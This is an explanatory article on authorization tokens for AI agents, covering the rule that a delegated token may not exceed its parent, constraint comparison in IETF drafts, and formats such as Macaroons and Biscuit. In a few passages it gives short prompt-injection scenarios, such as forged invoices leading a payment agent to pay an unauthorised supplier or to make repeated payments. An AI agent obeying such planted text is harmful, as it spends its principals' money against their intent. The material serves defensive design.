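# Delegated authority for AI agents: keeping a delegation from exceeding its parent, and testing that widened tokens are refused

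## Delegation tokens and the rule that a child may not exceed its parent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by calling tools, such as a database query or a bank transfer. Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents, which need permission to act on them. A delegation token supplies that permission as a signed or server-issued record that gives its holder a stated part of someone else's authority, where authority means the set of actions a holder may carry out, with their targets, parameters and times. An agent delegates from a parent token, and the resulting token is the child token. Under the rule of non-expansion, a child token permits nothing that its parent does not. A child that breaks this rule in any respect is a widened token, and any attempt to use it should be refused.

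### Why one agent passes authority to another

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes five layers between a request and its effect. A human user makes the request. The operator, the organisation that configures the agent, sets policy and supplies credentials. An orchestrator agent breaks the request into steps and assigns some to sub-agents. Tool endpoints, such as databases and payment services, perform the final operations. Authority passes down these layers from the user.

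A sub-agent rarely needs all the authority that the user has given the whole workflow. In *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, Niyikiza (2026) gives this as the reason to narrow authority at each step, since any excess can be misused when something goes wrong. A web page or an invoice may contain text written to redirect the agent that reads it, which is called prompt injection. A model may also make up a value, such as an account number. In either case, the agent can do as much harm as its authority allows.

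A cruder way to let an agent act is to give it the user's own card details or password. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider an agent that buys a flight. If the user pastes credit card details into the agent's context and tells it to keep to a budget, the budget holds only as long as the model follows the instruction and nobody tricks it. They prefer that the booking service store the card and enforce an explicit spending limit. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, compares sharing a password to giving a friend your personal entry code for a night club. You cannot withdraw the friend's access without changing your own code, and the club cannot tell which of you came in. The report calls this impersonation, and reserves the word delegation for permission that the giver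 can revoke separately and that leaves a record of who used it.

### What a token contains, and who issues, holds and checks it

Niyikiza's proposal specifies such a token for AI agents in detail. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards, lists it as an individual draft with no place yet in its publication process. A second draft, the IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), takes a similar approach and is meant to converge with Niyikiza's.

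In Niyikiza's format, each token carries an identifier, the name of its issuer, its issue and expiry times, and the holder's public key. It also records how many delegations separate it from the root token, the first in the chain, and how many delegations the chain may contain. The central part is a list of tools with limits on the arguments the agent may give them. A child token also carries a cryptographic fingerprint of its parent, so that nobody can later attach it to a different parent with compatible limits.

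In the draft's example, a root token lasts one hour and lets its holder read two quarterly reports and search an index without restriction. A child token made from it covers only the third-quarter report, leaves out the search tool, and expires half an hour after it is issued. Making a child token with equal or less authority than its parent is called attenuation.

An authorization server, the service that issues tokens, decides what authority the requesting agent should have and signs a root token for it. In Niyikiza's design, the agent holding that token can make and sign a child without contacting the server again, while in other designs the server issues every child. To act, an agent presents its token to an enforcement point, the component that permits or refuses an action before it happens. Niyikiza's design also requires the agent to sign each request with its private key. Other components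 can read tokens as they pass through model contexts, tool results and messages between agents, but the signature requirement makes a copied token useless to anyone without the key.

In South and colleagues' design, the user registers the agent with an identity provider and issues it a delegation token. The service that the agent contacts can verify who the agent is, for whom it acts and what it may do. Designers disagree about which of these components should compare a child with its parent, but they largely agree on what the comparison must establish.

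### A payment example

Suppose a company's authorization server issues a token to a purchasing agent. The agent may read invoices and pay suppliers A and B, at most €500 per payment, between 09:00 and 10:00, and it may delegate once. The purchasing agent gives a payment agent a child token to pay supplier A, at most €200 per payment, between 09:10 and 09:30. The table compares these two tokens with four widened child tokens, each of which exceeds the parent in one respect.

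| Token | Action class | Target | Limit per payment | Validity window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, held by the purchasing agent | read invoices, pay | suppliers A and B | €500 | 09:00–10:00 |
| Valid child, held by the payment agent | pay | supplier A | €200 | 09:10–09:30 |
| Child with a wider action class | pay, change bank details | supplier A | €200 | 09:10–09:30 |
| Child with a wider target | pay | suppliers A and C | €200 | 09:10–09:30 |
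| Child with a wider parameter | pay | supplier A | €800 | 09:10–09:30 |
| Child with a wider validity window | pay | supplier A | €200 | 09:10–10:30 |

The action class is the kind of operation, the target is the resource or recipient, and the parameters are the other values a token can limit. In this case, the only parameter is the amount. The validity window runs from the earliest to the latest time the token can be used.

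A child token that exceeds its parent in one respect breaks the rule, even if it is narrower in every other. The €800 token exceeds its parent by €300, although it covers one supplier instead of two and lasts twenty minutes instead of an hour. The size of the excess is also a poor guide to the harm. The token that adds a change of bank details keeps the €200 limit, yet one use of it could redirect every later payment to supplier A, including payments that employees make themselves after the token has expired.

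### The rule as set inclusion

Let A(T) stand for the set of actions that token T permits. Each member of the set is one fully specified action, with its class, its target, its parameters and a moment in time. "Pay supplier A €150 at 09:15" belongs to the set of the parent and to the set of the valid child. "Pay supplier B €150 at 09:15" belongs only to the parent's. Non-expansion then reads:

A(child) ⊆ A(parent)

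A child is valid if its parent permits every action that the child permits. A single action that the child permits and the parent does not is enough to show that the child is widened. For the €800 token, a payment of €700 to supplier A at 09:15 is such an action. There are too many possible actions to check each one, so to prove that a child is valid, one usually compares its limits with the parent's.

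The symbol ⊆ allows the two sets to be equal, so an agent may hand on exactly the authority it has. Niyikiza's draft accepts this, for example when an agent wants to move a task to another key. Handing on equal authority doesn't improve security, and the draft lets enforcement points log such tokens as unusual. Niyikiza states the rule for tools and arguments and keeps expiry as a separate condition. Here the set includes time, so one statement covers both conditions.

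The root's hold over the whole chain follows by transitivity. Call the root token T₀ and the tokens made from it, in order, T₁, T₂ and so on up to Tₙ, the one that an agent presents. If every delegation obeys the rule, then

A(Tₙ) ⊆ A(Tₙ₋₁) ⊆ … ⊆ A(T₁) ⊆ A(T₀)

The last delegation guarantees that any action in A(Tₙ) is also in A(Tₙ₋₁). The delegation before that guarantees that the action is in A(Tₙ₋₂), and so on, so after n steps the action is in A(T₀), however long the chain is. In the payment example, the purchasing agent's token is the root, so no descendant of it can authorise a single payment above €500.

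Whoever verifies a chain has to compare every token with its parent. Comparing only the last token with the root takes less work but can miss a violation. Suppose the chain allowed two delegations, and the payment agent, with its limit of €200, made a €400 token for a third agent. This comparison would accept the new token, which is below the root's €500 limit but is twice what its own parent permits. The purchasing agent's decision to allow only €200 would then have no effect.

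The number of delegations in a chain needs its own limit. In Niyikiza's scheme, the root has depth 0, each child has a depth one greater than its parent's, and holders can lower the maximum depth but never raise it. The payment agent's token has depth 1 in a chain whose maximum is 1, so the payment agent cannot delegate. Bucci and colleagues think such limits do harm, because an agent that may not delegate can share its secret key or forward requests on behalf of the other agent, and either way the record no longer shows who acted. Niyikiza partly agrees, warning that a maximum set too low adds to the pressure to reuse broader tokens directly. This objection does not affect the rule that a child may not exceed its parent, and Bucci and colleagues themselves insist that nobody can delegate a permission they lack.

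### Three faults that are easily confused

If the company finds it has paid supplier A far more than it meant to, non-expansion addresses only one of the possible faults.

The payment agent may have held a token for €800 although the parent token allowed only €500. A child token that grants more than its parent has been widened. Comparing the two tokens reveals the widening, and the enforcement point should have refused the payment.

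The authorization server may instead have given the purchasing agent a limit of €5,000, perhaps because nobody knew what the task would need. A child token for €800 is then valid, and every comparison in the chain succeeds, because the root was too broad from the start. Niyikiza lists this among the threats that the tokens do not mitigate. Bucci and colleagues use the term "authority creep" for the way this happens in ordinary use. A user begins with narrow permissions, tires of approving each new request, and eventually grants the agent broad permissions all at once.

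An agent can also misuse a valid token. Suppose a payment agent's token limits each payment to €200, and the agent makes ten payments of €200 in twenty minutes, following instructions in a forged invoice. Each payment is within the limit, and neither the agent's token nor its parent limits the total. Niyikiza's draft does not restrict which permitted actions an agent chooses, in what order or how many times, and leaves this to rate limits, logs and monitoring. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of bounds on the combined effect of many permitted actions among the main gaps in current designs.

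The payment record alone may not distinguish these cases. An investigator also needs the chain of tokens and the company's original intention.

### Capabilities and the confused deputy

The rule is about sixty years old. In 1966, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology design for computers that many people used at the same time gave each running computation a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and indicated whether the computation could read, write or execute it. A computation could grant capabilities to a subordinate one, with reduced rights if it chose, but could not grant anything that its own list did not already imply. This is essentially non-expansion. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defined a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter's right to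 the object it names. On a single computer, the operating system can prevent forgery by keeping these tickets out of a program's reach. A delegation token may pass between companies that share no operating system, so it needs a digital signature to prevent forgery.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident that persuaded Hardy that capabilities were necessary. Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler wrote usage statistics to a file in that directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

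The compiler had the right to overwrite the billing file, but the user did not. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from both its invoker and its own licence, with no way to indicate which to use for a given file. Checking file names would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had legitimate reasons to write there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. In Hardy's preferred solution, the user passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, so a user who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one.

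The same accident can happen to the payment agent. If it holds a child token for supplier A and also a standing login to the company's bank account, a request to pay supplier C may succeed through the login. The child token then fails to restrict the payment, even though it does not exceed its parent. Niyikiza proposes that the agent act under the token it received for the task, with no standing authority of its own. Even then, a token that covers several targets can be misused. Someone who can influence the purchasing agent might redirect a payment from supplier A to supplier B if its token permits both, which is a reason to make the token for each action as narrow as the task allows.

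### Fail-deny and fail-open

An enforcement point will sometimes receive a token it cannot evaluate, for example because the signature is damaged, the parent is missing, or the token contains a kind of limit the software does not support. A fail-deny system, which many specifications call fail-closed, refuses the action whenever authority is exceeded, missing, unreadable or impossible to check. A fail-open system lets the action proceed when the check produces no answer.

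Suppose the payment agent's token contained an additional limit, "only invoices that a manager has approved", and the enforcement point had no code for limits of this kind. A fail-open system would skip the limit and pay. Niyikiza's draft requires refusal because an unknown constraint is still a restriction that the issuer meant to enforce. Implementers could miss that this requirement covers only constraints inside the field that lists the permitted tools. Enforcement points must ignore unknown entries at the top level of the token, so an approval rule written there would have no effect at an enforcement point that had no code for it.

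The preference for refusal comes from the principle of fail-safe defaults in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the relevant page in *Principles*, for a course in computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to deny access by default and state the conditions under which the system permits it, because mistakes in such a system are easier to notice. An error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block legitimate access, and a user soon complains, whereas an error in a mechanism that identifies what to refuse tends to let something through and may go unnoticed in normal use. Failing to compare a child token with its parent is an error of the second kind. Well-behaved agents do not present widened tokens, so the system appears to work until somebody presents one on purpose.

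Refusal can also cause problems. In *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, Massacci questions whether denying access is still an adequate safe default for systems that control cars and aircraft. A supplier can usually wait while someone repairs a token, but an agent that operates machinery may need a safe fallback action when the enforcement point refuses its command. The designer has to authorise that action in advance.

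## How to tell whether one grant is narrower than another

To recognise and refuse a widened token, an enforcement point must compare the token's limits with its parent's. Each kind of limit therefore needs a defined order, which is a rule for deciding, given any two limits, whether one permits only what the other permits.

Comparing tokens one respect at a time is reliable only if the limits are independent. Suppose the purchasing agent could pay supplier A up to €500 but supplier B only up to €100. A child token that allowed up to €500 for either supplier would pass separate checks on supplier and amount, because it names no new supplier and no amount above €500. Yet it would permit a €300 payment to supplier B, which the parent does not. Niyikiza's draft, which calls its format the Attenuating Authorization Token (AAT), avoids this problem by limiting each argument of a tool separately.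 The tool's name stands for the action class, and the supplier and amount are arguments. With the draft's standard constraints, a payment limit cannot depend on the supplier, so the company would need two tokens or two payment tools to set these limits.

### Action classes

Suppose a parent token permits an agent to "manage" supplier records and a child token permits it to "delete" them. Whether the child is narrower depends on whether the operator's definition of "manage" includes deleting, which software can't determine by comparing the two words. Software that treats a name as covering every longer name that starts with it will also make mistakes. It will accept a "read-write" child under a "read" parent and a "payroll-edit" child under a "pay" parent, even though both children exceed their parent's authority.

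The simplest way to compare two grants is to require their capability names to be equal. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) treats each name as a string with no internal meaning and accepts it in a child only if the parent contains a name with exactly the same bytes. The profile leaves out wildcards and hierarchies because an enforcement point with its own matching rule could accept a chain that another would reject. AAT tool names work the same way. An enforcement point must not ignore case, decode characters or look up aliases, so "Pay" in a child fails under "pay" in its parent. A holder of "manage" can delegate only "manage" or nothing, so whoever issues the root token must list separately every operation that a later agent might need.

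A designer can also rank the classes. Hassan's profile has a field for the action class with three values, r, w and x, ranked from lowest to highest, and a child may keep its parent's value or take a lower one. This suits reading and writing, because permission to write can reasonably include permission to read. It suits the payment example badly, because neither permission to pay a supplier nor permission to change its bank details should include the other. Such classes need a partial order, in which some pairs are unranked. The operator would publish a table of which class includes which, and the enforcement point would refuse any pair that the table does not list.

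*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), the draft that defines the Agent Delegation Chain, compares grants by their names. Each name is made of segments separated by dots, and a parent's wildcard covers everything below its prefix. For example, "crm.*" covers "crm.read" and "crm.x.y.z" but not "crmx.read", because the match includes the dot. The format forbids a wildcard in the middle of a name, inside a segment or on its own. These restrictions make the comparison exact, but a wildcard still covers operations added after the server issued the token. If the company later adds "payments.change-bank-details", every holder of "payments.*" gains it. The root grant is then broader than before, and possibly broader than its issuer intended, even though no child has exceeded its parent.

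A tool's name can stay the same while its behavior changes, because the operator may alter the tool after the server has issued a token for it. *Attenuating Agent Tokens* (Niyikiza, 2026), the March version of the AAT draft, therefore recommended that tool names include a version number or a cryptographic fingerprint of the tool's contents. The June version's rules on tool names no longer include this recommendation.

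### Targets

File paths show most clearly why comparing targets' names as strings isn't enough. One of Asor's constraints requires only that a value begin with a given string. If a parent token uses it to limit an agent to files whose paths begin with "/invoices/2026", the agent can also read "/invoices/2026-salaries.csv". Ending the prefix with a slash prevents this but still allows "/invoices/2026/../../payroll.csv". In a file path, ".." means the folder above, so this path leads to "/payroll.csv", which is outside the permitted folder.

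The remedy is to normalise the path first by removing "." and redundant slashes and resolving each "..". Niyikiza describes a path constraint that does this and then compares whole folder names, so that "/invoices/2026-old" is not treated as inside "/invoices/2026". This constraint is only an example of how to extend the AAT format, whose standard constraints contain no rules for paths. The enforcement point and the tool must also normalise paths the same way. If the enforcement point treats "%2e%2e" as ordinary text and the tool later decodes it to "..", the agent can still leave the folder.

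Normalisation does not detect aliases. A file in the invoices folder may be a link to the payroll file, and a payment system may record supplier A under a supplier number, a trading name and two bank accounts. The enforcement point refuses an alias that is missing from a token's list of permitted suppliers, which may delay a legitimate payment, but it lets through an alias that is missing from a list of forbidden suppliers. Niyikiza makes the tool responsible for connecting a value to the right resource, so comparing tokens correctly offers no protection if the tool connects the value to the wrong one.

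*Overlaying Governance*, by Ibrahim and Li (2026), orders targets differently, using a graph of the relationships between users, agents and resources. Software checks the graph when an agent makes a request. If a file belongs to the folder "2026" and that folder belongs to "invoices", the software can follow the links and find that permission for "invoices" covers the file, whatever its name. This handles nested groups and folders well, but the answer depends on the state of the graph at the time of the request, so an enforcement point that has only the tokens cannot work it out.

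### Validity windows

A child's validity window lies inside its parent's if it starts no earlier and ends no later, so software has to check both ends. The purchasing agent's token runs from 09:00 to 10:00. A child that ran from 08:30 to 09:30 would last just as long and expire sooner, but its holder could act half an hour before the parent became valid.

The AAT time rules use only an issue time and an expiry time. A child may not expire after its parent or have an earlier issue time. JSON Web Token (JWT), the signed format on which AATs and Asor's tokens both build, also has a standard not-before field, but Niyikiza's draft neither defines it for AATs nor compares it. If the server signs the purchasing agent's token at 08:30 and adds a not-before time of 09:00, an enforcement point that implements only the draft's rules will ignore that time, as it would any unknown top-level field, and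 allow payments from 08:30. A general JWT library may check the field anyway, so two enforcement points could treat the same token differently.

The issue time partly makes up for this. An enforcement point refuses an AAT whose issue time is too far in the future, and Niyikiza recommends a margin of 30 seconds. A token with an issue time of 09:00 would then fail before 08:59:30. But the draft tells issuers to write the current time, so the server can't properly sign that token until 09:00.

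In Asor's format, the enforcement point checks the not-before time of every token in the chain that has one. An agent can give a child token an earlier start than its parent's, or no start, without making the child invalid, but the parent's start still applies. A tester therefore has to present the chain before the parent's start and check that the enforcement point refuses it.

Software should allow a margin for clock error only when it checks a token against a clock. Comparing a child's expiry with its parent's involves no clock, because both are recorded numbers. If software allowed 30 seconds there too, each delegation could add 30 seconds, and after ten delegations the last token could expire five minutes after the root. Niyikiza allows no margin on expiry at all. The two drafts differ on the exact second of expiry, when an AAT has already expired but one of Asor's tokens is still valid.

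Some periods have no fixed order. A month, for example, may be shorter or longer than 30 days. Hassan's profile can require a minimum age for a customer's account, and a child token may keep or raise its parent's minimum but not lower it. To keep these ages comparable, the profile accepts them only in days or in years of exactly 365 days, not in months. Similarly, a spending limit of 500 is comparable with a limit of 200 only if both tokens fix the currency.

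### How AATs compare parameters

The AAT draft defines nine types of constraint on an argument. The table shows when a child's constraint is valid if the parent has a constraint of the same type.

| Constraint | What it requires of the argument | Condition on the child |
|---|---|---|
| exact | equals one value | has the same value |
| range | is a number between two bounds, either of which the issuer may omit | has bounds at least as tight as the parent's |
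| one_of | is on a list | lists only values from the parent's list |
| not_one_of | is not on a list | excludes everything the parent excludes |
| subset | is a list with only allowed elements | allows only elements the parent allows |
| contains | is a list with all required elements | requires everything the parent requires |
| wildcard | has any value | has a parent that is also a wildcard |
| all | satisfies every nested constraint | has a separate, equally strict or stricter constraint for each of the parent's |
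| any | satisfies at least one nested constraint | has only constraints that are at least as strict as one of the parent's |

The direction of the comparison depends on the constraint type. Removing an entry narrows one_of, subset and any, but widens not_one_of, contains and all. If the parent's not_one_of constraint excludes suppliers C and D, a child that excludes only C has a shorter list but more authority, because it permits payments to D. Code that reuses the one_of comparison for not_one_of will therefore accept children that the enforcement point should refuse.

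The issuer can specify whether a range includes each of its bounds. If the parent permits amounts below €500 and the child permits amounts up to and including €500, the child is wider by a single value. A missing bound means the range has no limit on that side. A child that sets a maximum of €200 but omits its parent's minimum of €0 therefore exceeds its parent, because it permits negative amounts, which a payment system might treat as collecting money from the supplier.

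Checking an "all" constraint requires a search. Suppose a parent's "all" contains two ranges for the same amount, with maximums of €500 and €200, and the child's contains ranges with maximums of €100 and €300. Software that works through the parent's list might pair €500 with €100, the first stricter value it finds. It would then have only €300 left for the parent's €200 and would wrongly refuse the child. The draft requires the software to go back and try other pairings, so it would find that €300 fits under €500 and €100 under €200, and accept the child.

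A few pairs of different types are also valid. A child may put an exact value under a parent's range or one_of constraint if the value satisfies it, and may put any type under a wildcard. The enforcement point must refuse every combination the rules do not list. Nine types give 81 parent-child combinations. Under the published rules, only 19 can be valid, and the other 62 must fail whatever values they contain. Niyikiza requires implementers to test all the combinations.

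### Empty and missing limits

An AAT lists the tools its holder may use, each with a map from arguments to constraints. Leaving the payment tool off the list prevents the holder from making payments, but including it with an empty map allows any payment, so the shortest possible entry for a tool grants the most authority.

Suppose the purchasing agent's token limits the supplier to A or B and the amount to €500, and a child token has an empty constraint map for the same tool. The child is wider, but a program that compares each of the child's constraints with the parent's won't detect this, because the child has none to compare. The program should start from the parent's constraints and look for each of them in the child.

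When a parent's map is not empty, the AAT rules require the child's map to name exactly the same arguments. This is because an enforcement point requires the agent to supply every argument named in a non-empty map and no others. If the child drops "supplier" and keeps only "amount", it permits only calls without a supplier, which the parent forbids. If it adds "currency", it permits only calls with a currency, which the parent also forbids. A parent with an empty map permits calls with any arguments, so its child may name any arguments.

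An issuer who wants later agents to be able to restrict the currency has to name "currency" in the root token, with a wildcard if the root should not limit it. Otherwise, a child token that adds a currency limit is invalid. The same child is valid in Asor's format, which treats a missing constraint as no limit and so lets a child add constraints but not drop any of its parent's.

In Hassan's profile, a child token that omits a condition its parent carries makes the whole chain invalid. If no token in the chain mentions the condition, the issuer's published minimum applies. One such condition is a budget for the number of writes across the whole chain. Comparing two budgets only requires comparing two numbers, but enforcing one requires the enforcement point to keep a count of writes.

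### Sound, complete and decidable comparison

A comparison is sound if it accepts a child only when the child permits nothing beyond its parent. It is complete if it accepts every such child. It is decidable if some procedure always finishes with an answer, whatever the two tokens contain. Security requires soundness, since a comparison that accepted every child would be complete but would not stop a widened token. Soundness and decidability alone are not enough for a usable system, because a comparison that refused every child would have both and still make delegation impossible.

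Niyikiza requires every type of constraint that someone adds to the format to have a comparison that is decidable and sound. In symbols, if the comparison accepts a child's constraint under its parent's, then for every value v:

child permits v ⇒ parent permits v

The draft also requires the comparison to be deterministic, so that two independent implementations always agree. Otherwise, an attacker could look for the more lenient one. The draft does not require completeness, and the standard constraints are not complete.

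For example, a parent might limit the amount with a range up to €500, and its child might use one_of to permit only €100 or €200. Both values are below €500, so the child permits nothing the parent forbids. The enforcement point must still refuse it, because one_of under a range is not among the valid combinations. Wrapping the two amounts in "any" does not help, because the rules do not list that combination either.

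An incomplete comparison can make delegation less secure as well as less convenient. The agent in this example could replace the two amounts with a range from €100 to €200. The enforcement point would accept the range, but it also permits a payment of €150. To permit only the two amounts, the agent would have to make a child token for each. Exclusion lists are even harder to narrow. If a parent permits every supplier except C, its holder cannot make a child for supplier A alone, because the rules do not let a child replace `not_one_of` with an exact value. The holder can only add more exclusions. Issuers who expect further delegation should therefore list the suppliers they permit.

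The March version of the draft offered more expressive constraints, including text patterns, regular expressions and formulas in a small programming language, which are much harder to compare. Two regular expressions can look different and match the same text, and some dialects are so powerful that no procedure can compare every pair. Niyikiza therefore accepted a child's regular expression only if it was identical to its parent's, character for character. This rule never lets a wider expression through, but it also prevents an agent from narrowing one. The June version, numbered 01, removed these constraints, along with the one for "not", and kept only types with simple rules for comparison. It was still the latest in the IETF's listing in October 2026 and expires on 17 December unless a new version replaces it.

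### Richer policy languages

A company may still need a limit that the nine types cannot express, such as €500 for supplier A and €100 for supplier B. Niyikiza suggests that extensions could use a policy language like Cedar, Amazon's language for writing access rules. A Cedar policy can combine conditions on the user, the resource and the circumstances of a request, so one policy could contain both payment limits.

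Evaluating a policy and comparing two policies are separate tasks. An enforcement point evaluates a policy when it decides whether the agent may pay supplier B €90 now. To compare two policies, it must establish that no possible payment would satisfy the child's policy but fail the parent's. Amazon designed Cedar without loops and other features that would make this comparison impossible, and automated solvers can perform it. Niyikiza warns that an AAT extension must specify a sound and deterministic comparison, because a language's ability to decide individual requests is not enough.

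Most of the added work falls on the enforcement point, which needs a parser, an evaluator and probably a solver instead of a few comparisons of lists and numbers. An error in this extra code could let a widened token through. Its running time is also harder to predict. Niyikiza requires extensions to document their computational complexity, but the draft gives no measurements for Cedar. Fewer enforcement points would accept the tokens, because one that does not support an extension must refuse every token that uses it. A company whose limits are mostly lists and maximum amounts is likely better off with two tokens that use standard constraints.

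### Reject, cut down or restrict by construction

Once a system can compare grants, its designer has to choose how it handles a request that exceeds the parent grant. For example, the payment agent might request a token that allows €800 per payment when the parent grant allows only €500.

Niyikiza and Hassan both reject such a token. In the AAT format, the purchasing agent can sign it, but the enforcement point refuses the chain that contains it, even for a payment of €400, which the parent would have allowed. Hassan explicitly forbids an enforcement point from accepting the chain up to the faulty token and ignoring the rest. Anyone who needs more authority has to obtain a new root through a separate step that shows the extra authority to the person who consents.

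The system can instead cut the request down to its overlap with the parent. Asor builds every child this way. If an agent asks for permission to pay suppliers A and C up to €800 until 10:30, the overlap with the purchasing agent's token is supplier A, €500 and 10:00. The child cannot be wider than its parent, whatever the agent asked for. However, the agent may not notice the reduction until a payment fails halfway through a task. In Asor, the enforcement point also compares each token with its parent, in case someone signs a wider child without following the procedure.

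In some formats, later additions can only restrict. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let a holder add conditions to an existing token, and the enforcement point permits an action only if it satisfies all of them. Biscuit, a later format, applies the same idea with public-key signatures. If C₁ to Cₙ are the sets of actions that satisfy each added condition, the authority of the final token is

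A(Tₙ) = A(T₀) ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

An agent can add "at most €800" to a token that already contains "at most €500", but this changes nothing because a payment of €600 still fails the older condition. The enforcement point never has to compare two grants, so a condition can be as complicated as the software can evaluate. The drawback is that a reader has to check every condition to know what the token allows.

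The expected test result differs between these designs. In the table, we assume that the enforcement point works correctly and that the payment agent tries to use its €800 token for supplier A at 09:15.

| Treatment | Attempt to make the €800 token | Payment of €400 | Payment of €600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | may succeed, depending on who signs | refuse | refuse |
| Cut down | yields a token for €500 | permit | refuse |
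| Restrict by construction | succeeds, and the €500 limit remains | permit | refuse |

The payment of €600 is the essential test because it should fail in every design. A payment of €900 would be a poor substitute because it exceeds the child's own limit, so it would fail even if the system never compared the child with its parent. The payment of €400 shows whether the system rejects the whole token or only the excess. A system may correctly respond to a request for €800 by returning a token for €500, so a tester who expects an error at that point would wrongly report a fault.

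## The case for checking the rule in the token chain itself

An enforcement point can compare a child token with its parent only if it has both, so some designers want an agent to present its whole chain of tokens with every request. The delegating agent makes and signs the child token itself, and the enforcement point checks each token against the one before it. Niyikiza calls this offline verification because the enforcement point needs only the chain and the public key of the authorization server that signed the root token.

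### The argument for leaving the server out

OAuth, the framework many web services use to give programs limited access, already has a standard way to narrow a token. The agent sends its token to the authorization server and asks for a narrower one. Each delegation therefore has to wait for a reply, and no agent can delegate while the server is down. Niyikiza argues that this suits agents badly because they call tools in quick succession and sometimes run with an unreliable connection. Suppose the purchasing agent has 40 invoices and needs a separate child token for each, limited to one supplier and one exact amount. It would have to wait for 40 replies from the server, whereas it could avoid the wait by signing the tokens itself. A developer who finds the waiting too slow may reuse one broad token instead.

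Delegation also crosses company boundaries. An outside company that carries out the payments may have no connection to the purchasing company's authorization server, but it can verify a signed chain once it has that server's public key. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a customer-records service lets an outside analytics firm read part of a client's data. The records service signs a child token that the analytics firm cannot delegate further, and the authorization server takes no part in the individual analyses.

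Li and colleagues add that the authorization server then does not automatically receive information about which agent worked for which, or when. But the chain shows every service that receives it the tools, limits and keys of each agent between the root and the request, so the payment company could see how the purchasing company organises its agents.

The check also does not depend on what the model does. A forged invoice may lead the purchasing agent to sign a token for supplier C, but the enforcement point compares the token's list of suppliers with the parent's and refuses the token, whatever reason the agent gives. This is a strong argument against relying on instructions in a prompt, but it does not favour chains over servers, because an authorization server that compared the two lists would refuse the token just as reliably.

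### SPKI certificates

The idea that a chain of signed statements can carry its own evidence of authority is older than AI agents. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999) describes certificates "whose main purpose is authorization rather than authentication". An SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure) certificate can give a permission directly to a key, whereas an ordinary certificate links a key to a name, and a service then has to look up what that name may do.

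To evaluate a chain, software turns each certificate into a record with five parts: the issuer's key I, the subject S who receives the permission, a yes-or-no value D for whether the subject may delegate, the authorization A and the validity period V. In the reduction rule of Ellison and colleagues, two records combine into one:

(I₁, S₁, D₁, A₁, V₁) + (I₂, S₂, D₂, A₂, V₂) → (I₁, S₂, D₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, V₁ ∩ V₂)

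The rule applies only if the recipient of the first certificate issued the second (S₁ = I₂) and D₁ is "yes". Software applies the rule repeatedly until one record remains, showing what the last holder may do on the first issuer's authority.

Suppose the server's certificate lets the purchasing agent pay up to €500 between 09:00 and 10:00, and the purchasing agent issues the payment agent a certificate for €800 between 09:10 and 10:30. Together, the two certificates let the payment agent pay up to €500 between 09:10 and 10:00. The extra €300 and 30 minutes have no effect, so nobody has to check separately whether the second certificate is narrower than the first.

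The hard part is then computing the overlap. *A Note On SPKI's Authorisation Syntax* describes permissions made from sets, ranges, prefixes and wildcards. In one of its examples, a single expression covers two departments and two operations, and so stands for four permissions. Software needs a correct rule for the overlap of each pair of forms, such as a list of amounts and a range, and an error in such a rule could widen authority just as an error in a comparison could. The delegation value is also only yes or no, so a company cannot use it to permit exactly one further delegation, which the token in the payment example does.

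### Macaroons

Macaroons achieve the same narrowing with a computation called an HMAC, which takes a secret key and a message and produces a short tag. Only someone who has the key can compute the tag. The server creates a macaroon with an identifier and uses its own secret key, K, to compute the first tag:

t₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

A holder who wants to add a restriction cᵢ, called a caveat, uses the current tag as the key for the next one:

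tᵢ = HMAC(tᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

The holder then passes on the identifier and all the caveats, but only the newest tag. Suppose the server adds "at most €500" and the purchasing agent adds "at most €200". The payment agent receives the two caveats and t₂. It would need t₁ to remove the €200 limit, and it cannot work out t₁ from t₂. The service that checks the macaroon starts from K, recomputes every tag in order and compares the last one with the tag it received. It then tests the payment against each caveat.

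Macaroons need no comparison between parent and child, so developers cannot forget to make one. They can still write code that evaluates a caveat incorrectly, or that lets a request through when it has a caveat the code does not recognise.

The main drawback is that checking a macaroon requires K. Asor rejects the format because every service that verified tokens would also hold the key that creates them. If the outside payment company had K, it could make itself a macaroon with no caveats. It could instead send each macaroon back to the purchasing company's server for checking, but the offline design is meant to avoid that call. A company that runs all its own services may find either arrangement acceptable. Niyikiza adds that the HMAC chain does not make the holder prove possession of a key, so anyone who copies a macaroon can use it within its limits.

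### Biscuit

Biscuit removes the shared secret by using key pairs, in which a private key makes a signature and a public key checks it. A token consists of blocks. The server puts a new public key in the first block, signs the block, and gives the holder the matching private key. To narrow the token, the holder writes a second block with the extra restrictions and another new public key, and signs it with the private key that came with the token. The next agent receives both blocks but only the newest private key. It cannot drop the second block, because presenting the first block alone requires the earlier private key.

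A service checks the first signature with the server's public key, and each block contains the key for checking the next signature. The payment company can therefore verify tokens without being able to create them.

Holders write restrictions in a form of Datalog, a language for deriving conclusions from facts and rules. If the payment agent asks to pay supplier A €150, the enforcement point provides the operation, supplier and amount as facts. A restriction such as `check if amount($a), $a <= 200` succeeds if the amount is at most 200, and every check in every block must succeed. One check can also combine conditions, so it could allow up to €500 for supplier A and €100 for supplier B. The standard AAT constraints cannot combine conditions in this way.

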